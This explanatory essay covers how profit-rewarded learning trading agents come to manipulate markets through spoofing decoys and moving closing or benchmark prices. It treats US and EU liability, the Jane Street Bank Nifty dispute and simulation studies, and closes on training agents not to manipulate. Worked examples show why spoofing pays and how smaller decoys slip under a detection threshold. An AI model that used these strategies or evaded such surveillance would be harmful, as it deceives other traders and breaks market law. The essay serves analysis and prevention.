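An agent on an ordinary electronic order book can hardly break the ban in the first row, because the ban doesn't apply where an exchange's matching system automatically gives each order the best available price. Where it does apply, *Deterring Disruption* (Kluchenek, 2013) describes it as strict liability, which means that the CFTC needn't prove any fault.

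The spoofing ban is hard to apply to the agent in the example. In one sense the agent did plan to cancel its large orders, because it learned to place them only as part of a sequence that ends in cancelling them. But the Act applies to persons, not programs, so the CFTC would have to show that somebody at the firm intended the cancellations, and in this example nobody did.

Older cases about trading programs didn't have this gap, because a person had designed the deception. The first case under the ban, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, was against Panther Energy Trading in July 2013. Two years later a jury convicted Panther's owner, Michael Coscia, in the first criminal trial for spoofing. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders had traded but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that acted like a decoy.

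Evidence of intent from outside the trading record often matters as much as the record itself. In discussing recent American actions against a fund founder accused of spoofing, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) cite his notes and search history as the kind of material that can prove intent.

For a learning agent, the nearest equivalents are the reward formula, the test reports, the surveillance alerts and what the staff wrote about them. A formula that rewarded the agent for pushing the price would be strong evidence of intent, but a reward for profit proves very little, since almost every trading firm wants profit. If a compliance officer flagged the pattern in the first week and managers kept the agent running because it made money, though, a court could reasonably infer intent from then on.

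The general anti-fraud rules are easier to apply because recklessness can satisfy their state-of-mind requirement. American courts usually define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that presents a danger so obvious the defendant must have known of it. A firm might meet that definition if it never tested its agent in a market that reacts to orders, but probably not if it tested for spoofing and missed it. Ropes & Gray (2026) identifies proving intent as a key difficulty in applying section 10(b) to algorithms that develop manipulative patterns on their own.

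### The European rules start with the effect

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article expressly covers placing and cancelling orders by algorithm with either effect. The United Kingdom kept the same core definition after leaving the EU. A trader who shows a legitimate reason is exempt only if the conduct also follows a market practice that the regulator has formally accepted, and few such practices exist.

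The agent's sell orders signalled a supply of 10,000 contracts when it was trying to buy. Other traders lowered their prices in response, and the agent bought from them. On these facts, the firm has very probably broken Article 12 in its first month, before anyone there knew what the agent was doing. The fact that each false signal lasted only a second doesn't help the firm, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2011 case about the earlier directive that a price can be artificial without staying artificial for any minimum time.

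Intent still matters as evidence in European cases. Each of the agent's sell orders was real while it stood, and anyone could have bought from it. The signal is false because the agent would almost always withdraw the orders before anyone did, and a regulator has to show this from the pattern. The EU's list of manipulative practices describes spoofing as placing orders the trader doesn't intend to execute. A regulator can show that lack of intent far more easily from 2,000 repetitions than from one.

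EU law requires member states to criminalise manipulation only when it is serious and intentional, so the main risk for a firm whose agent manipulates the market unintentionally is a fine rather than a criminal penalty. Each country's maximum fine for manipulation by a company must be at least €15 million or 15 per cent of yearly turnover.

The EU's Listing Act of 2024 amended the regulation, and important changes took effect in June 2026. These changes mostly concern what companies must disclose to investors and leave the effect-based definition of manipulation in place.

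### Duties to control the program

A second group of rules applies even when no one has manipulated the market. The American market access rule, under which Knight Capital paid its fine, covers brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or their customers. The broker must have controls that reject duplicate orders, orders above set credit or capital limits, and orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes. It must manage these controls directly and exclusively, with narrow exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year. A trading firm that isn't a broker doesn't have these duties, but its orders must pass through the controls of a broker that does.

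The European duties reach the trading firm directly. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, requires effective controls to ensure that a firm's trading systems cannot be used for market abuse. A technical standard known as RTS 6 fills in the details:

- The firm must test an algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it, and keep the test environment separate from live trading.
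- It must begin live trading within preset limits on such things as order numbers, order values and positions.
- Before each order leaves, automatic checks must apply price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages.
- Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and must be able to cancel every unfilled order at once.
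- An automated surveillance system must look for signs of manipulation in all the firm's orders and trades.

RTS 6 dates from 2017 and assumes that an algorithm changes only when a programmer changes it. An agent that keeps learning during live trading changes its policy continually, and the changes eventually add up to a substantial update that nobody has tested. The simplest way to comply is to freeze the policy during live trading, retrain it separately and test each new version before release. A firm may also struggle to meet some RTS 6 articles if it can't explain its algorithm's behaviour. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists these articles in an annex.

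Britain has kept its own version of RTS 6, and in August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority published a review of how trading firms apply it. The EU's AI Act doesn't list trading algorithms among its high-risk uses, so these financial rules are still the main source of duties for a trading agent in Europe.

### What a program can check

Many of these duties are easy to write as code, but the ban on manipulation can be only partly coded, because checking for manipulation requires more information than a single order contains.

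| What the rule concerns | What the program has to see | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Order size, price, number of messages | The order, recent messages and current quotes | Before the order leaves |
| Position and credit | All holdings and unfilled orders | Before the order leaves |
| Wash trades, in which one owner is both buyer and seller | The firm's unfilled orders in every account | Usually before the order leaves |
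| Spoofing | Orders, trades and cancellations in sequence | Once a pattern begins to form |
| Moving the close | The firm's share of closing trades and every position settled on that price | During the closing period |
| Intent or legitimate purpose | Designs, test results and messages as well as trades | It can only collect evidence for a person |

Even the wash-trade check needs some judgement. A program can stop the agent from buying its own sell order, but two unrelated strategies at a large firm may happen to trade with each other. American brokerage rules generally accept such trades as genuine, though they require firms to prevent a pattern of self-trades within one algorithm or among related ones.

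To check for spoofing, a program can take the amount the agent cancels on the other side of the order book in the second after each trade and divide it by the size of the trade. In the example this ratio is 10,000/500, or 20. A market maker that buys 500 contracts and then replaces its own sell order for 500 has a ratio of 1, so a threshold of 10 would separate the two. But the threshold could also flag a firm that has done nothing wrong. If one desk is selling 10,000 contracts for a client and cancels because good news has just arrived, while another desk has just bought 500 for its own reasons, the firm's combined ratio is also 20. An agent could also stay under the threshold by using smaller decoys more often.

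When the agent places the 10,000 sell orders, no program can determine for certain whether the agent will cancel them. A firm that wants to block spoofing in advance has to replace the legal rule with a stricter one. The firm could, for instance, forbid the agent to have more than 500 contracts on sale while it is trying to buy. This would prevent the spoofing in the example, along with some legitimate trading.

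Manipulation of the closing price can be hard to detect because the profit may appear in another account. An agent may buy a futures contract heavily in the last minutes of trading, perhaps at a loss, because an option in another account pays out according to the contract's settlement price. A program that monitors only the futures contract would miss the option. On American futures exchanges, reckless disregard of orderly trading is enough to violate the closing-period rule, so a firm that fails to connect the two accounts may take a greater legal risk than it does with spoofing. That rule doesn't cover trading on stock exchanges, where the SEC would have to rely on the securities laws.

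### An alleged manipulation across two markets

The largest recent dispute of this kind concerns the American trading firm Jane Street and India's Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. The case involves a firm's trading strategies, not a learning agent, but rewarding an agent for combined profit would encourage it to find the alleged scheme. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) made its allegations in an interim order of July 2025, attached to the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

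The order details trading on 17 January 2024, when Bank Nifty options expired and their final value depended on the index at the close. Measured by equivalent exposure to the index, trading in the options was 353 times as large as trading in the 12 shares in the index. A trader who could move the share prices could therefore profit in the much larger options market.

The Bank Nifty index opened well below its previous close. According to SEBI, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees of the bank shares and their futures during the morning, and accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of trading in most of them. The index rose by more than 600 points in the first eight minutes. Over the morning the firm also built option positions, with an exposure of 321 billion rupees, that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures aggressively at a loss until the close, while the options rose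 in value. The firm made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

With exposures of that size, a 1 per cent fall in the index would cost about 0.44 billion rupees on the shares and futures and earn about 3.2 billion on the options. SEBI alleges the same pattern on 15 days, and a second strategy of heavy trading towards the close on other days. It puts the unlawful gains at about 48.4 billion rupees.

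Jane Street denies manipulation. Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* that the firm calls its trades conventional index arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of two linked assets and selling the other. The firm also argues that the bank shares sometimes moved against its trades. The trade sizes don't fit this explanation well, because the two sides of a pure arbitrage should roughly balance and here one was about seven times the other. But a firm can hold an arbitrage and a separate bet on the index at the same time, and the imbalance alone doesn't prove that Jane Street bought the shares to mislead anyone.

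SEBI's evidence on price impact is weaker than it looks. SEBI compared the price of each Jane Street purchase with the price of the trade before it and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank, a share that traded at around 1,000 rupees, this gives an upward push of 1,653 rupees, although the share fell by 6.45 rupees in that period. The total comes from thousands of rises averaging about a quarter of a rupee, most of which other trades soon reversed. It shows the firm bought aggressively, but any large buyer in a hurry would produce a similar figure. SEBI also chose nearly all the days it examined from the firm's 30 most profitable in these options, so they can't show how often the same trading lost money.

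The case remains unresolved. SEBI barred Jane Street from trading but lifted the bar later in July 2025, after the firm deposited the alleged gains in escrow. The firm then asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to order the release of more documents. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports the firm's argument that two reviews in late 2024, one by the exchange and one by a SEBI department, found no proof of manipulation. SEBI's counsel replied that the firm had already received enough material and should explain its trades. In October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. That decision concerns access to documents and will not settle whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

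In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street against large positions in index options. Tiwari, in *Jane Street to SAT*, reports that the firm complained at the hearings that nobody had told it what counted as large, although an internal SEBI report had mentioned a figure of around 5 billion rupees. A program can't enforce a limit on "large" positions until someone chooses a number, and a firm that chooses its own may later find that the regulator had a lower one in mind.

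### Who should answer for a strategy nobody chose?

Lawyers disagree about how serious the gap in intent is. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* that opaque learning systems can defeat traditional tests of liability, including intent and causation. Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, developed the argument for American law in a series of articles in 2026. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) quotes his view that manipulation law "has always been built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". He wants Congress to act promptly instead of leaving the courts to settle the question one enforcement case at a time. In September, Hall (2026) wrote that over the summer he had still treated as hypothetical a system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed.

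One answer is to hold the firm liable for inadequate control. This doesn't require establishing what the agent intended, and it puts the duty on the people who can test the agent and switch it off. The law already works this way in part. For example, the SEC fined Knight Capital without claiming that anyone there had meant to buy billions of dollars' worth of shares. The disadvantage is that liability depends on the firm's procedures rather than on what its agent did. A firm with thorough tests and good records could keep the 100,000 its agent made by spoofing. Another firm could be fined for poor records even though its agent had harmed nobody.

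Another option is to extend liability for spoofing to recklessness or negligence. Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether a reasonably careful firm would have discovered what its agent was doing. In the example it surely would have, since the firm's own order records contain 2,000 repetitions of the same sequence. This is less obvious for an agent that spreads its orders over several markets, and courts would have to decide how much testing is reasonable while the methods are still changing. The standard would probably rise over time. Ropes & Gray cite studies in which agents discovered manipulative strategies without human direction, and each such study makes it harder for a firm to call the result unforeseeable.

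European law judges trading by its effect, so the firm in the example is liable whatever its intent. This puts honest traders at risk, because a pension fund that sells a large holding also moves the price, and a market maker cancels most of its orders. Regulators still have to separate these effects from misleading ones, and in the Jane Street case two years of detailed data have not settled that question. A broad definition also doesn't guarantee deterrence. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* argues that manipulation is so hard to detect across Europe's fragmented markets that wrongdoers often don't bear the costs of what they do.

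A combination of these answers seems better than any one of them. The case for judging by effect is strongest when the firm only has to hand back the profit, because it has no good claim to money its agent made by misleading people, whatever anyone intended. Further fines could depend on whether the firm was careless, and prison sentences on intent. This would also give the firm a financial reason to look for spoofing before a regulator does.

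American law doesn't yet go as far as European law. In June 2026, eight House Democrats asked the SEC whether existing securities law is adequate for AI agents that trade for retail customers, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). A firm that trades in both the US and Europe can't wait for the answer, because the agent in the example would already expose it to a European fine.

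## How profit-seeking agents come to manipulate prices

In the last section's example, the agent's reward was profit after costs, and nobody at the firm designed its decoy orders. Such an agent will manipulate a market if doing so raises its reward and training gives it enough chances to learn this. Whether manipulation is profitable depends on how prices and other traders respond to the agent's orders. Researchers have mostly studied this by modeling that response and looking for the most profitable trades.

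### Buying slowly and selling all at once

The simplest way to manipulate a price uses only ordinary trades in one asset. The trader buys, which pushes the price up, and then tries to sell at the higher price. This usually fails because selling pushes the price back down and both trades have costs. It can work only if buying moves the price more than selling does.

The economists Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl made this idea precise in 2004. A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. Let v be the number of shares bought in a step, with sales as negative numbers. Price manipulation, in their sense, is possible if some round trip makes money on average:

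v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0, and expected final cash > 0

The trader has no information about where the price is heading, so any expected profit must come from the effect of its own trades on the price. The definition doesn't require deception, so a trade that meets it isn't automatically illegal.

Suppose a share costs 100 and buying one share permanently raises the price by 1. A trader buys one share in each of four steps and then sells all four at once. Every trade fills midway between the price before it and the price after it.

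| Trade | Price before and after | Price per share | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | 100 to 101 | 100.50 | −100.50 |
| Buy 1 | 101 to 102 | 101.50 | −101.50 |
| Buy 1 | 102 to 103 | 102.50 | −102.50 |
| Buy 1 | 103 to 104 | 103.50 | −103.50 |
| Sell 4, if impact grows with the square root of size | 104 to 102 | 103 | +412 |
| Sell 4, if impact is linear | 104 to 100 | 102 | +408 |

The purchases cost 408. With square-root impact, selling four shares moves the price by √4 = 2, so the trader gets back 412, a profit of 4. With linear impact, the sale moves the price by 4 and the profit is 0. Huberman and Stanzl showed that when impact is permanent and doesn't change over time, only linear impact rules out this kind of profit.

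The trader in the example buys four shares and sells four, so a cost of 0.50 on each would cancel the profit. The profit also shrinks if part of each purchase's price impact fades before the final sale.

The example is mainly a warning about simulators. The average price impact of large orders grows roughly with the square root of their size. But a simulator that applies this rule to every small trade, and makes the impact permanent, creates a free profit that may not exist in any real market. An agent trained there can learn to push prices, and may keep doing so after deployment even if this is no longer profitable.

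### A learning agent against an estimated model

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an agent could learn such round trips, and whether it would do better than a trader who knows the form of the market's price impact but has to estimate its parameters.

In their simulated market, buying v shares raises the price permanently by

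f(v) = θ × v^δ

and selling lowers it by the same rule. The buyer pays the previous price plus a temporary cost of κv per share, and the price also moves at random with volatility σ. The researchers set θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and δ to 0.1, so doubling the size of a trade increases its permanent impact by only 7 per cent. Each episode has 21 steps and must end with no holding. If q is the number of shares held after a step, the expected profit is

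sum of f(v) × q − κ × sum of v²

The first sum is the gain from raising the price of shares the trader already holds. The second is the temporary cost, which grows faster than the gain as trades get larger, so the most profitable trades are small. According to the paper's formulas, the best strategy with one buying speed and one selling speed buys about 0.18 shares in each of the first 18 steps, sells 1.10 in each of the last three, and earns about 0.001 on average.

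The learning agent used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which trains one neural network to choose the size of each trade and another to estimate the reward that will follow. It observed only the time, its holding and the price. Over 500 training episodes, it settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last step.

For the comparison, Tsaknaki and colleagues simulated 500 or 5,000 large orders traded at a constant pace and estimated θ, κ and δ from the results. An optimiser then calculated the best round trip from those estimates. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times because the outcome depended heavily on the sample. Two other strategies used the true values of θ, κ and δ. The table gives average profits over 1,000 test episodes, in units of 0.0001.

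| Strategy | High volatility (0.0168) | Middle (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated model, 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated model, 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| True values, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True values, full optimisation | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At high volatility, neither the agent nor the strategies with the true values made a profit that the test could distinguish from luck, and the estimated models lost heavily. At middle volatility, the agent's profit was statistically significant. The model estimated from 5,000 orders roughly broke even. Only 5 per cent of its repetitions gave a significant result, which is about what chance alone would produce. At low volatility, that model earned more than twice as much as the agent, but it had ten times as much data. With equal amounts of data, the agent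 did better at every level of volatility. (The paper's text credits the 500-order model with beating the agent at low volatility, but its own results show a large loss.)

The estimated models lost so much because small errors lead to oversized trades. In one low-volatility sample of 500 orders, the estimate of κ was a third of the true value. That error alone would make the best two-speed strategy trade 3.4 times too much, turning an expected profit of 10 units into a loss of 58.

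Volatility makes the profit from a given round trip harder to detect. It doesn't reduce that profit on average, because it doesn't appear in the formula for expected profit. At the high level, an average profit of 5 units would take roughly 30,000 round trips to stand out from chance. The high level is also the most realistic of the three, because the researchers based it on Microsoft's share price in 2018. The other two are about a sixth and an eighth as high.

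The assumed price impact is also unusually favourable to manipulation. If δ were 0.5, as in the square-root example, the best two-speed round trip would earn only about 5 per cent as much. The estimation method comes from a 2005 study of real share orders, in which Robert Almgren and colleagues found that permanent impact was close to linear.

### Did the agent discover manipulation?

The agent's reward makes the result harder to interpret. Buying v shares at price S costs money, so the cash flow in each step is

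−Sv − κv²

But the paper gives the agent's reward as

Sv − κv²

The first term has the wrong sign, so it rewards the agent for spending money. The single-step reward is highest at v = S/(2κ), which is always a purchase. Even at a share price of 1, this would be 1,667 shares, far above the limit of 15 per step. Tsaknaki and colleagues link the agent's buying to this formula. When they reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead.

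The direction of trading therefore came from the reward rather than from anything the agent had learned about price impact. In this market, selling short gradually and buying back at the end is just as profitable as buying gradually and selling at the end. The agent also didn't need to discover the final sale, since the rules required it to end with no holding.

Many trade sizes would have worked. Buying a constant amount per step for 20 steps and selling it all in the last step is profitable on average if the amount is below about 0.14 shares. The spread of the agent's test results suggests that it bought about 0.05 shares per step at all three levels of volatility. The printed reward doesn't explain why it bought so little. If the agent had bought the maximum of 15 shares in each of 20 steps and then sold all 300, it would have lost about 28, more than 20,000 times the profit available.

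Correcting the sign wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the agent also discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99. If it sells a share short in the first step and buys it back 20 steps later at the same price, the purchase counts only 82 per cent as much as the sale. The agent would therefore have a reason to sell first even in a market where no round trip makes money. Using undiscounted cash flow over the whole episode as the reward would avoid this.

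The experiment shows that a learning agent can end up manipulating prices profitably, but not that it learned to do so by searching for profit. A better test would train the same agent in a market with linear impact. If it still bought for 20 steps and then sold, the opportunity for profit couldn't explain its behaviour. Tsaknaki and colleagues don't report such a test. Their result still suggests that a mistake in the reward can produce manipulation by accident.

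An earlier experiment by Takanobu Mizuta (2020) may be better evidence that an agent can discover manipulation. As Tsaknaki and colleagues describe it, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful strategies, was run in an artificial market and learned to push up a price and then sell. The other simulated traders followed trends, so they bought as the price rose. The manipulation therefore needed traders who could be misled by a rising price, but not a special formula for price impact.

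### Losing money to move a reference price

Linear impact doesn't prevent manipulation when the trader holds a second position whose value depends on the same price. Suppose an agent holds a contract on 10,000 shares that pays the difference between the closing price and 100. Each share it buys just before the close raises the price by 0.001, and the price returns to 100 overnight.

If the agent buys 5,000 shares, it pushes the closing price to 105 and pays 102.50 on average. The next morning, selling them pushes the price from 100 down to 95, so it receives 97.50 on average. It loses 25,000 on the shares, but the contract pays 50,000. In general, for a contract on H shares, a purchase of n shares and an impact of k per share,

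profit = kHn − kn²

The agent profits most when it buys half as many shares as the contract covers, here 5,000. If the impact didn't fade overnight, the agent could sell the shares without a loss and would gain by buying as many as possible.

An agent could easily find this strategy by trial and error. The gain on the contract grows in proportion to the purchase, while the loss on the shares grows with the square of the purchase. If the agent happens to buy 100 shares near the close during training, it gains 1,000 on the contract and loses only 10 on the shares, so the reward encourages it to buy more next time. Trading fees would discourage this only when the contract is small. With a fee of 0.05 per share on each purchase and sale, pushing the price is still profitable if the contract covers more than 100 shares.

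In 2023 Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman studied this kind of manipulation in a simulated market. One trader had outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from the market's own trades. By manipulating the benchmark, this trader earned less from trading in the market but gained more than enough on the outside holdings to make up the difference. Gu, Wang and colleagues cite the study in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* as an example of how deep reinforcement learning can find manipulative practices when profit is the only goal.

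The reward's scope matters here as much as its formula. If the reward covers only the agent's shares, buying before the close counts as a loss, so training discourages it. But a firm can't always leave the second position out of the reward. An agent that hedges options, for example, can't learn whether its hedge works unless its reward covers both the options and the shares.

The opportunity also depends on how the benchmark is calculated. A price taken from a few trades at the close is relatively cheap to move. If the contract settled on an average over the whole day, a purchase in the last few minutes would change the payment much less.

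### Giving an agent the option to spoof

Spoofing works differently, because it relies on other traders reacting to orders that rarely trade.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models the decision to spoof as movement on a small grid. Each cell represents a level of growth in a trader's account, and buying or selling either of two futures contracts moves the trader to a neighbouring cell. One cell is blocked because too few people are trading one of the contracts. The trader can take one of four honest actions, take the manipulative version of one, or do nothing. A manipulative purchase represents a whole spoofing sequence, from the decoy order to the purchase at a better price, and moves the obstacle out of the way.

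The researchers also modelled pinging, in which a trader places orders and cancels them almost instantly to find large hidden ones. The trader can't see the hidden orders directly, so this version of the model adds uncertain observations about where they are.

In an illustration based on share-index prices from 1995, the manipulative strategy grew the account faster than honest trading or holding the contracts. The researchers supplied the manipulative actions and assumed they would work, so this isn't evidence that an agent would invent spoofing. The model is more useful for studying when a trader who already knows how to spoof would do so, and how higher costs might change that choice.

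### When ordinary orders combine into spoofing

In 2023, Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and Gabriel García Arenas examined whether an agent could arrive at spoofing without being given it as a ready-made action. García Arenas develops the model in his 2025 doctoral thesis, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*.

Their agent is a market maker. At each step it can place a small or large limit order to buy or sell, trade one share with a market order, or do nothing. Any unfilled order expires before the next step. The agent observes its inventory and whether the best prices in the order book have mostly buy orders, mostly sell orders or a rough balance. To measure this, García Arenas uses the volume imbalance:

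(buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

Above one third, the book counts as mostly buy orders, and below minus one third as mostly sell orders.

The imbalance affects how quickly orders fill. When buy orders dominate, other traders tend to expect a price rise and buy immediately, which fills waiting sell orders. In Nasdaq data for Apple from April 2023, market orders to buy arrived about nine times as often when the book was mostly buy orders as when it was mostly sell orders. The next table gives the chance that a limit order for Apple shares at the best price would fill within one second.

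| Order book | Sell order fills | Buy order fills |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly buy orders | 19.1% | 11.8% |
| Balanced | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Mostly sell orders | 10.5% | 22.0% |

Suppose the agent wants to sell a share when the book is mostly sell orders. It can place a sell order immediately, with a 10.5 per cent chance of a sale each second. Or it can spend the first second placing a large buy order. If this shifts the book towards buy orders and other traders add their own, the book may still be mostly buy orders after the large order expires. If it is, the agent has a 19.1 per cent chance of selling in each following second.

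If the order book stays in the same state each time and the large order doesn't fill, the honest approach has a 19.9 per cent chance of a sale within two seconds, compared with 19.1 per cent for the decoy. Within three seconds, the chances are 28.3 per cent for the honest approach and 34.6 per cent for the decoy. Neither a large buy order nor an ordinary sell order is manipulative by itself, but an agent that looks far enough ahead can learn to place the buy order first and then sell.

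García Arenas derives conditions that someone can test with market data. Sell orders must fill most often when the book is mostly buy orders and least often when it is mostly sell orders, with the opposite pattern for buy orders. Four further conditions then guarantee that manipulation is the best policy for some level of tolerance to inventory risk:

1. When the book is mostly buy orders, a sell order is more likely to fill than a buy order.
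2. When it is mostly sell orders, a buy order is more likely to fill than a sell order.
3. A large order makes the book more likely to tilt towards its own side than it would be otherwise.
4. The highest fill rates for buying and selling are close enough to each other. This is a technical condition that simplifies the proof.

The proof concerns the best policy, so it applies to any learning algorithm that finds that policy, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network will find it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so manipulation can still be profitable when some of them fail.

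García Arenas tested the conditions on six Nasdaq stocks, with decisions every half second, every second and every five seconds. The first two conditions held in all 18 cases, and the fourth failed only for Microsoft at half-second intervals. These tests assume that a large order always moves the order book in the intended direction. The highest failure rate at which the third condition still holds is between 20 and 50 per cent for most of the stocks, but only 4 to 20 per cent for Cisco and Intel.

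The evidence is weakest on how other traders would react to a decoy. The fill rates come from hypothetical orders placed at the back of the queue in historical data, and no algorithm traded in the market. Traders might respond less to an order that appears suddenly and lasts only a second than to the genuine imbalances in the data.

The main model also assumes that at most one share of the large order can trade. In a real market, one big seller could fill the whole order and leave the agent with far more shares than it wanted. Manipulation still appeared in simulations that allowed two shares to trade, but the risk there is much smaller than the risk of having the whole order filled.

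### Why tolerance of inventory risk matters

The market maker's reward at each step is

change in wealth − αq²

where q is its inventory after the step and α is the weight of the inventory penalty. An agent that holds two shares pays a penalty of 4α per step, and one that holds three pays 9α.

A decoy increases these penalties because it delays the sale and may itself fill, leaving the agent with another share to sell. In the Apple example, the decoy has a 22 per cent chance of filling in the first second. With a small α, the penalties for the wait and the extra share are small, so manipulation is the best choice in more situations. With a large enough α, the agent never manipulates. García Arenas shows that as α rises, the best action for an agent with shares to sell moves in order through small buy orders, large buy orders, large sell orders, small sell orders and finally an immediate sale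 at the market price, though it may skip some of them.

An agent with a very small α may even do better if its decoy fills, because it has then bought at the lower of the two quoted prices and has a good chance of selling soon at the higher one. García Arenas uses the word "spoofing" only when the agent does better if the decoy doesn't fill. The other kind of decoy still misleads traders, but it is less clearly covered by an American ban that depends on an intent to cancel.

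A designer might cause manipulation by adjusting a setting that seems to concern only risk. Reducing the inventory penalty to earn more from market making can make decoy orders profitable, even if nothing else in the reward changes. Raising the penalty until manipulation stops isn't a good general remedy, because the agent may then sell its inventory at the market price so readily that it no longer works as a market maker.

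As the spread narrows, the range of α at which manipulation pays shrinks, and with no spread the range disappears. The agent then gains nothing by waiting for a limit order to fill, because it can trade immediately at the same price.

García Arenas also tried versions with a fixed end to trading, a price trend and several price levels, and manipulation appeared in all of them. In another version, two market makers could learn to coordinate their manipulation.

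### Spoofing in liquid markets

In a liquid market, people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. Gu and colleagues tested how liquidity affects spoofing by simulating nine markets that differed in how closely a market maker placed its orders around the asset's estimated value.

Each market had 24 traders besides the spoofer, half of whom ignored the order book. The other half used recent orders to judge which prices were likely to be accepted, and treated an unfilled buy order as a sign that its price was too low. The spoofer placed a buy order for 200 units just below the highest bid. Such a large unfilled order made lower bids seem unlikely to be accepted, so these traders bid more. The spoofer also placed an order to sell one unit to them at a higher price.

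Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets. In the most liquid one, the best price for a spoofer to sell at was only 10 ticks above the asset's estimated value, compared with 140 in the least liquid. (A tick is the smallest possible price change.) The market maker's sell orders limited the manipulation by showing other traders that lower prices were still available and by undercutting the spoofer's sell order.

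Speed mattered more in liquid markets. A spoofer that could update its orders about every 50 steps, instead of every 167, earned 34.5 per cent more in the most liquid market but only 12.6 per cent more in the least liquid. Spoofing in the most liquid market depended on making many small profits, so trading more often helped more.

Gu and colleagues trained one version of the spoofer with reinforcement learning, but it chose only the price of the sell order. The decoy was built into its strategy, so the experiment measures how profitable spoofing is, not whether an agent would discover it. All the spoofers made some profit, even in the most liquid market. The researchers compared these markets with ones that had no spoofer, so they can't tell how much of the profit came from the decoys and how much the same sell orders would have earned without them.

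Gu and colleagues say that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about liquidity. In the grid model, liquidity helps the spoofer because its trades go through more quickly. But that model has no market maker whose orders compete with the spoofer's and steady the price. Gu and colleagues' result is therefore more convincing for markets with a market maker, and García Arenas's finding about narrow spreads supports it.

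High liquidity doesn't fully protect a stock from manipulation. Cisco and Intel had average spreads of almost exactly one tick, yet both met the conditions for manipulation if the decoy worked nearly every time.

### Evidence from real markets

None of these experiments put a learning agent into a live market. Each also depends on a particular market weakness, such as uneven price impact, a benchmark that is cheap to move or traders who react to misleading orders. Research on real spoofing can at least show whether traders react to misleading orders in practice.

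García Arenas summarises several studies of spoofing. One used Korea Exchange records that identified individual traders, and found that spoofing earned substantial extra profits. Another, of Canadian shares, found that spoofing increased volatility and slowed the adjustment of prices to new information. The Dutch regulator AFM surveyed algorithmic trading firms and found that volume imbalance was one of the main inputs to their programs, so spoofing may deceive automated traders too.

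The studies are less clear about where spoofing happens most. In Korea, spoofers tended to target volatile shares in smaller companies, which fits the idea that illiquid markets are more vulnerable. But a study of the Taiwan Futures Exchange found more spoofing where trading volume was high. The two findings may be compatible, because high volume doesn't always mean that a market can absorb large orders easily, and spoofers need enough other traders to deceive.

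These studies concern spoofing in general. They make it plausible that a capable learning agent would find a profitable opportunity to spoof, but they don't show how often deployed agents find one. The simulations can't show this either, because researchers chose market conditions in which manipulation could be profitable. The evidence justifies testing any agent that can move prices, but it isn't enough to estimate how many already manipulate them.

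Market conditions can also change after a test. García Arenas notes that fill rates may shift as other traders adapt to an algorithm. If decoys become common, traders may rely less on the order book, and spoofing may become unprofitable. It can become profitable when spreads widen or when new traders arrive who rely heavily on order book imbalance. An agent that had no reason to manipulate when the firm first trained it could therefore learn to do so when retrained on newer data, even with the same reward.

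## Training an agent not to manipulate

A designer can train an agent not to manipulate a market by removing the actions that manipulation requires or by subtracting the firm's expected fines from the agent's reward. The designer can also use a manipulation detector, a model that scores a sequence of orders by how closely it resembles a known form of manipulation. The score can then be used to reduce the agent's reward or change its choice of action.

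### Removing actions

Spoofing requires orders that wait in the order book, so an agent that can only buy immediately, sell immediately or do nothing can't spoof, however profitable spoofing would be.

Restricting an agent's actions helps only if the designer removes the right ones. In García Arenas's model of a market maker, removing the ability to cancel orders would achieve nothing, because unfilled orders expire by themselves and a large one can still serve as a decoy. An agent limited to immediate trades can still buy heavily before the close to move a reference price.

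Removing actions that can be used to manipulate also has a drawback, because honest traders use the same actions. A market maker needs limit orders, and if it couldn't cancel them, it would have to trade at outdated prices whenever news arrived.

### Subtracting expected fines

Suppose a spoofing sequence earns 100, regulators detect one sequence in 20, and the fine is 1,000. The expected fine is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the agent still gains 50 on average and learns to spoof. To remove the incentive, the fine has to exceed

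gain / chance of detection

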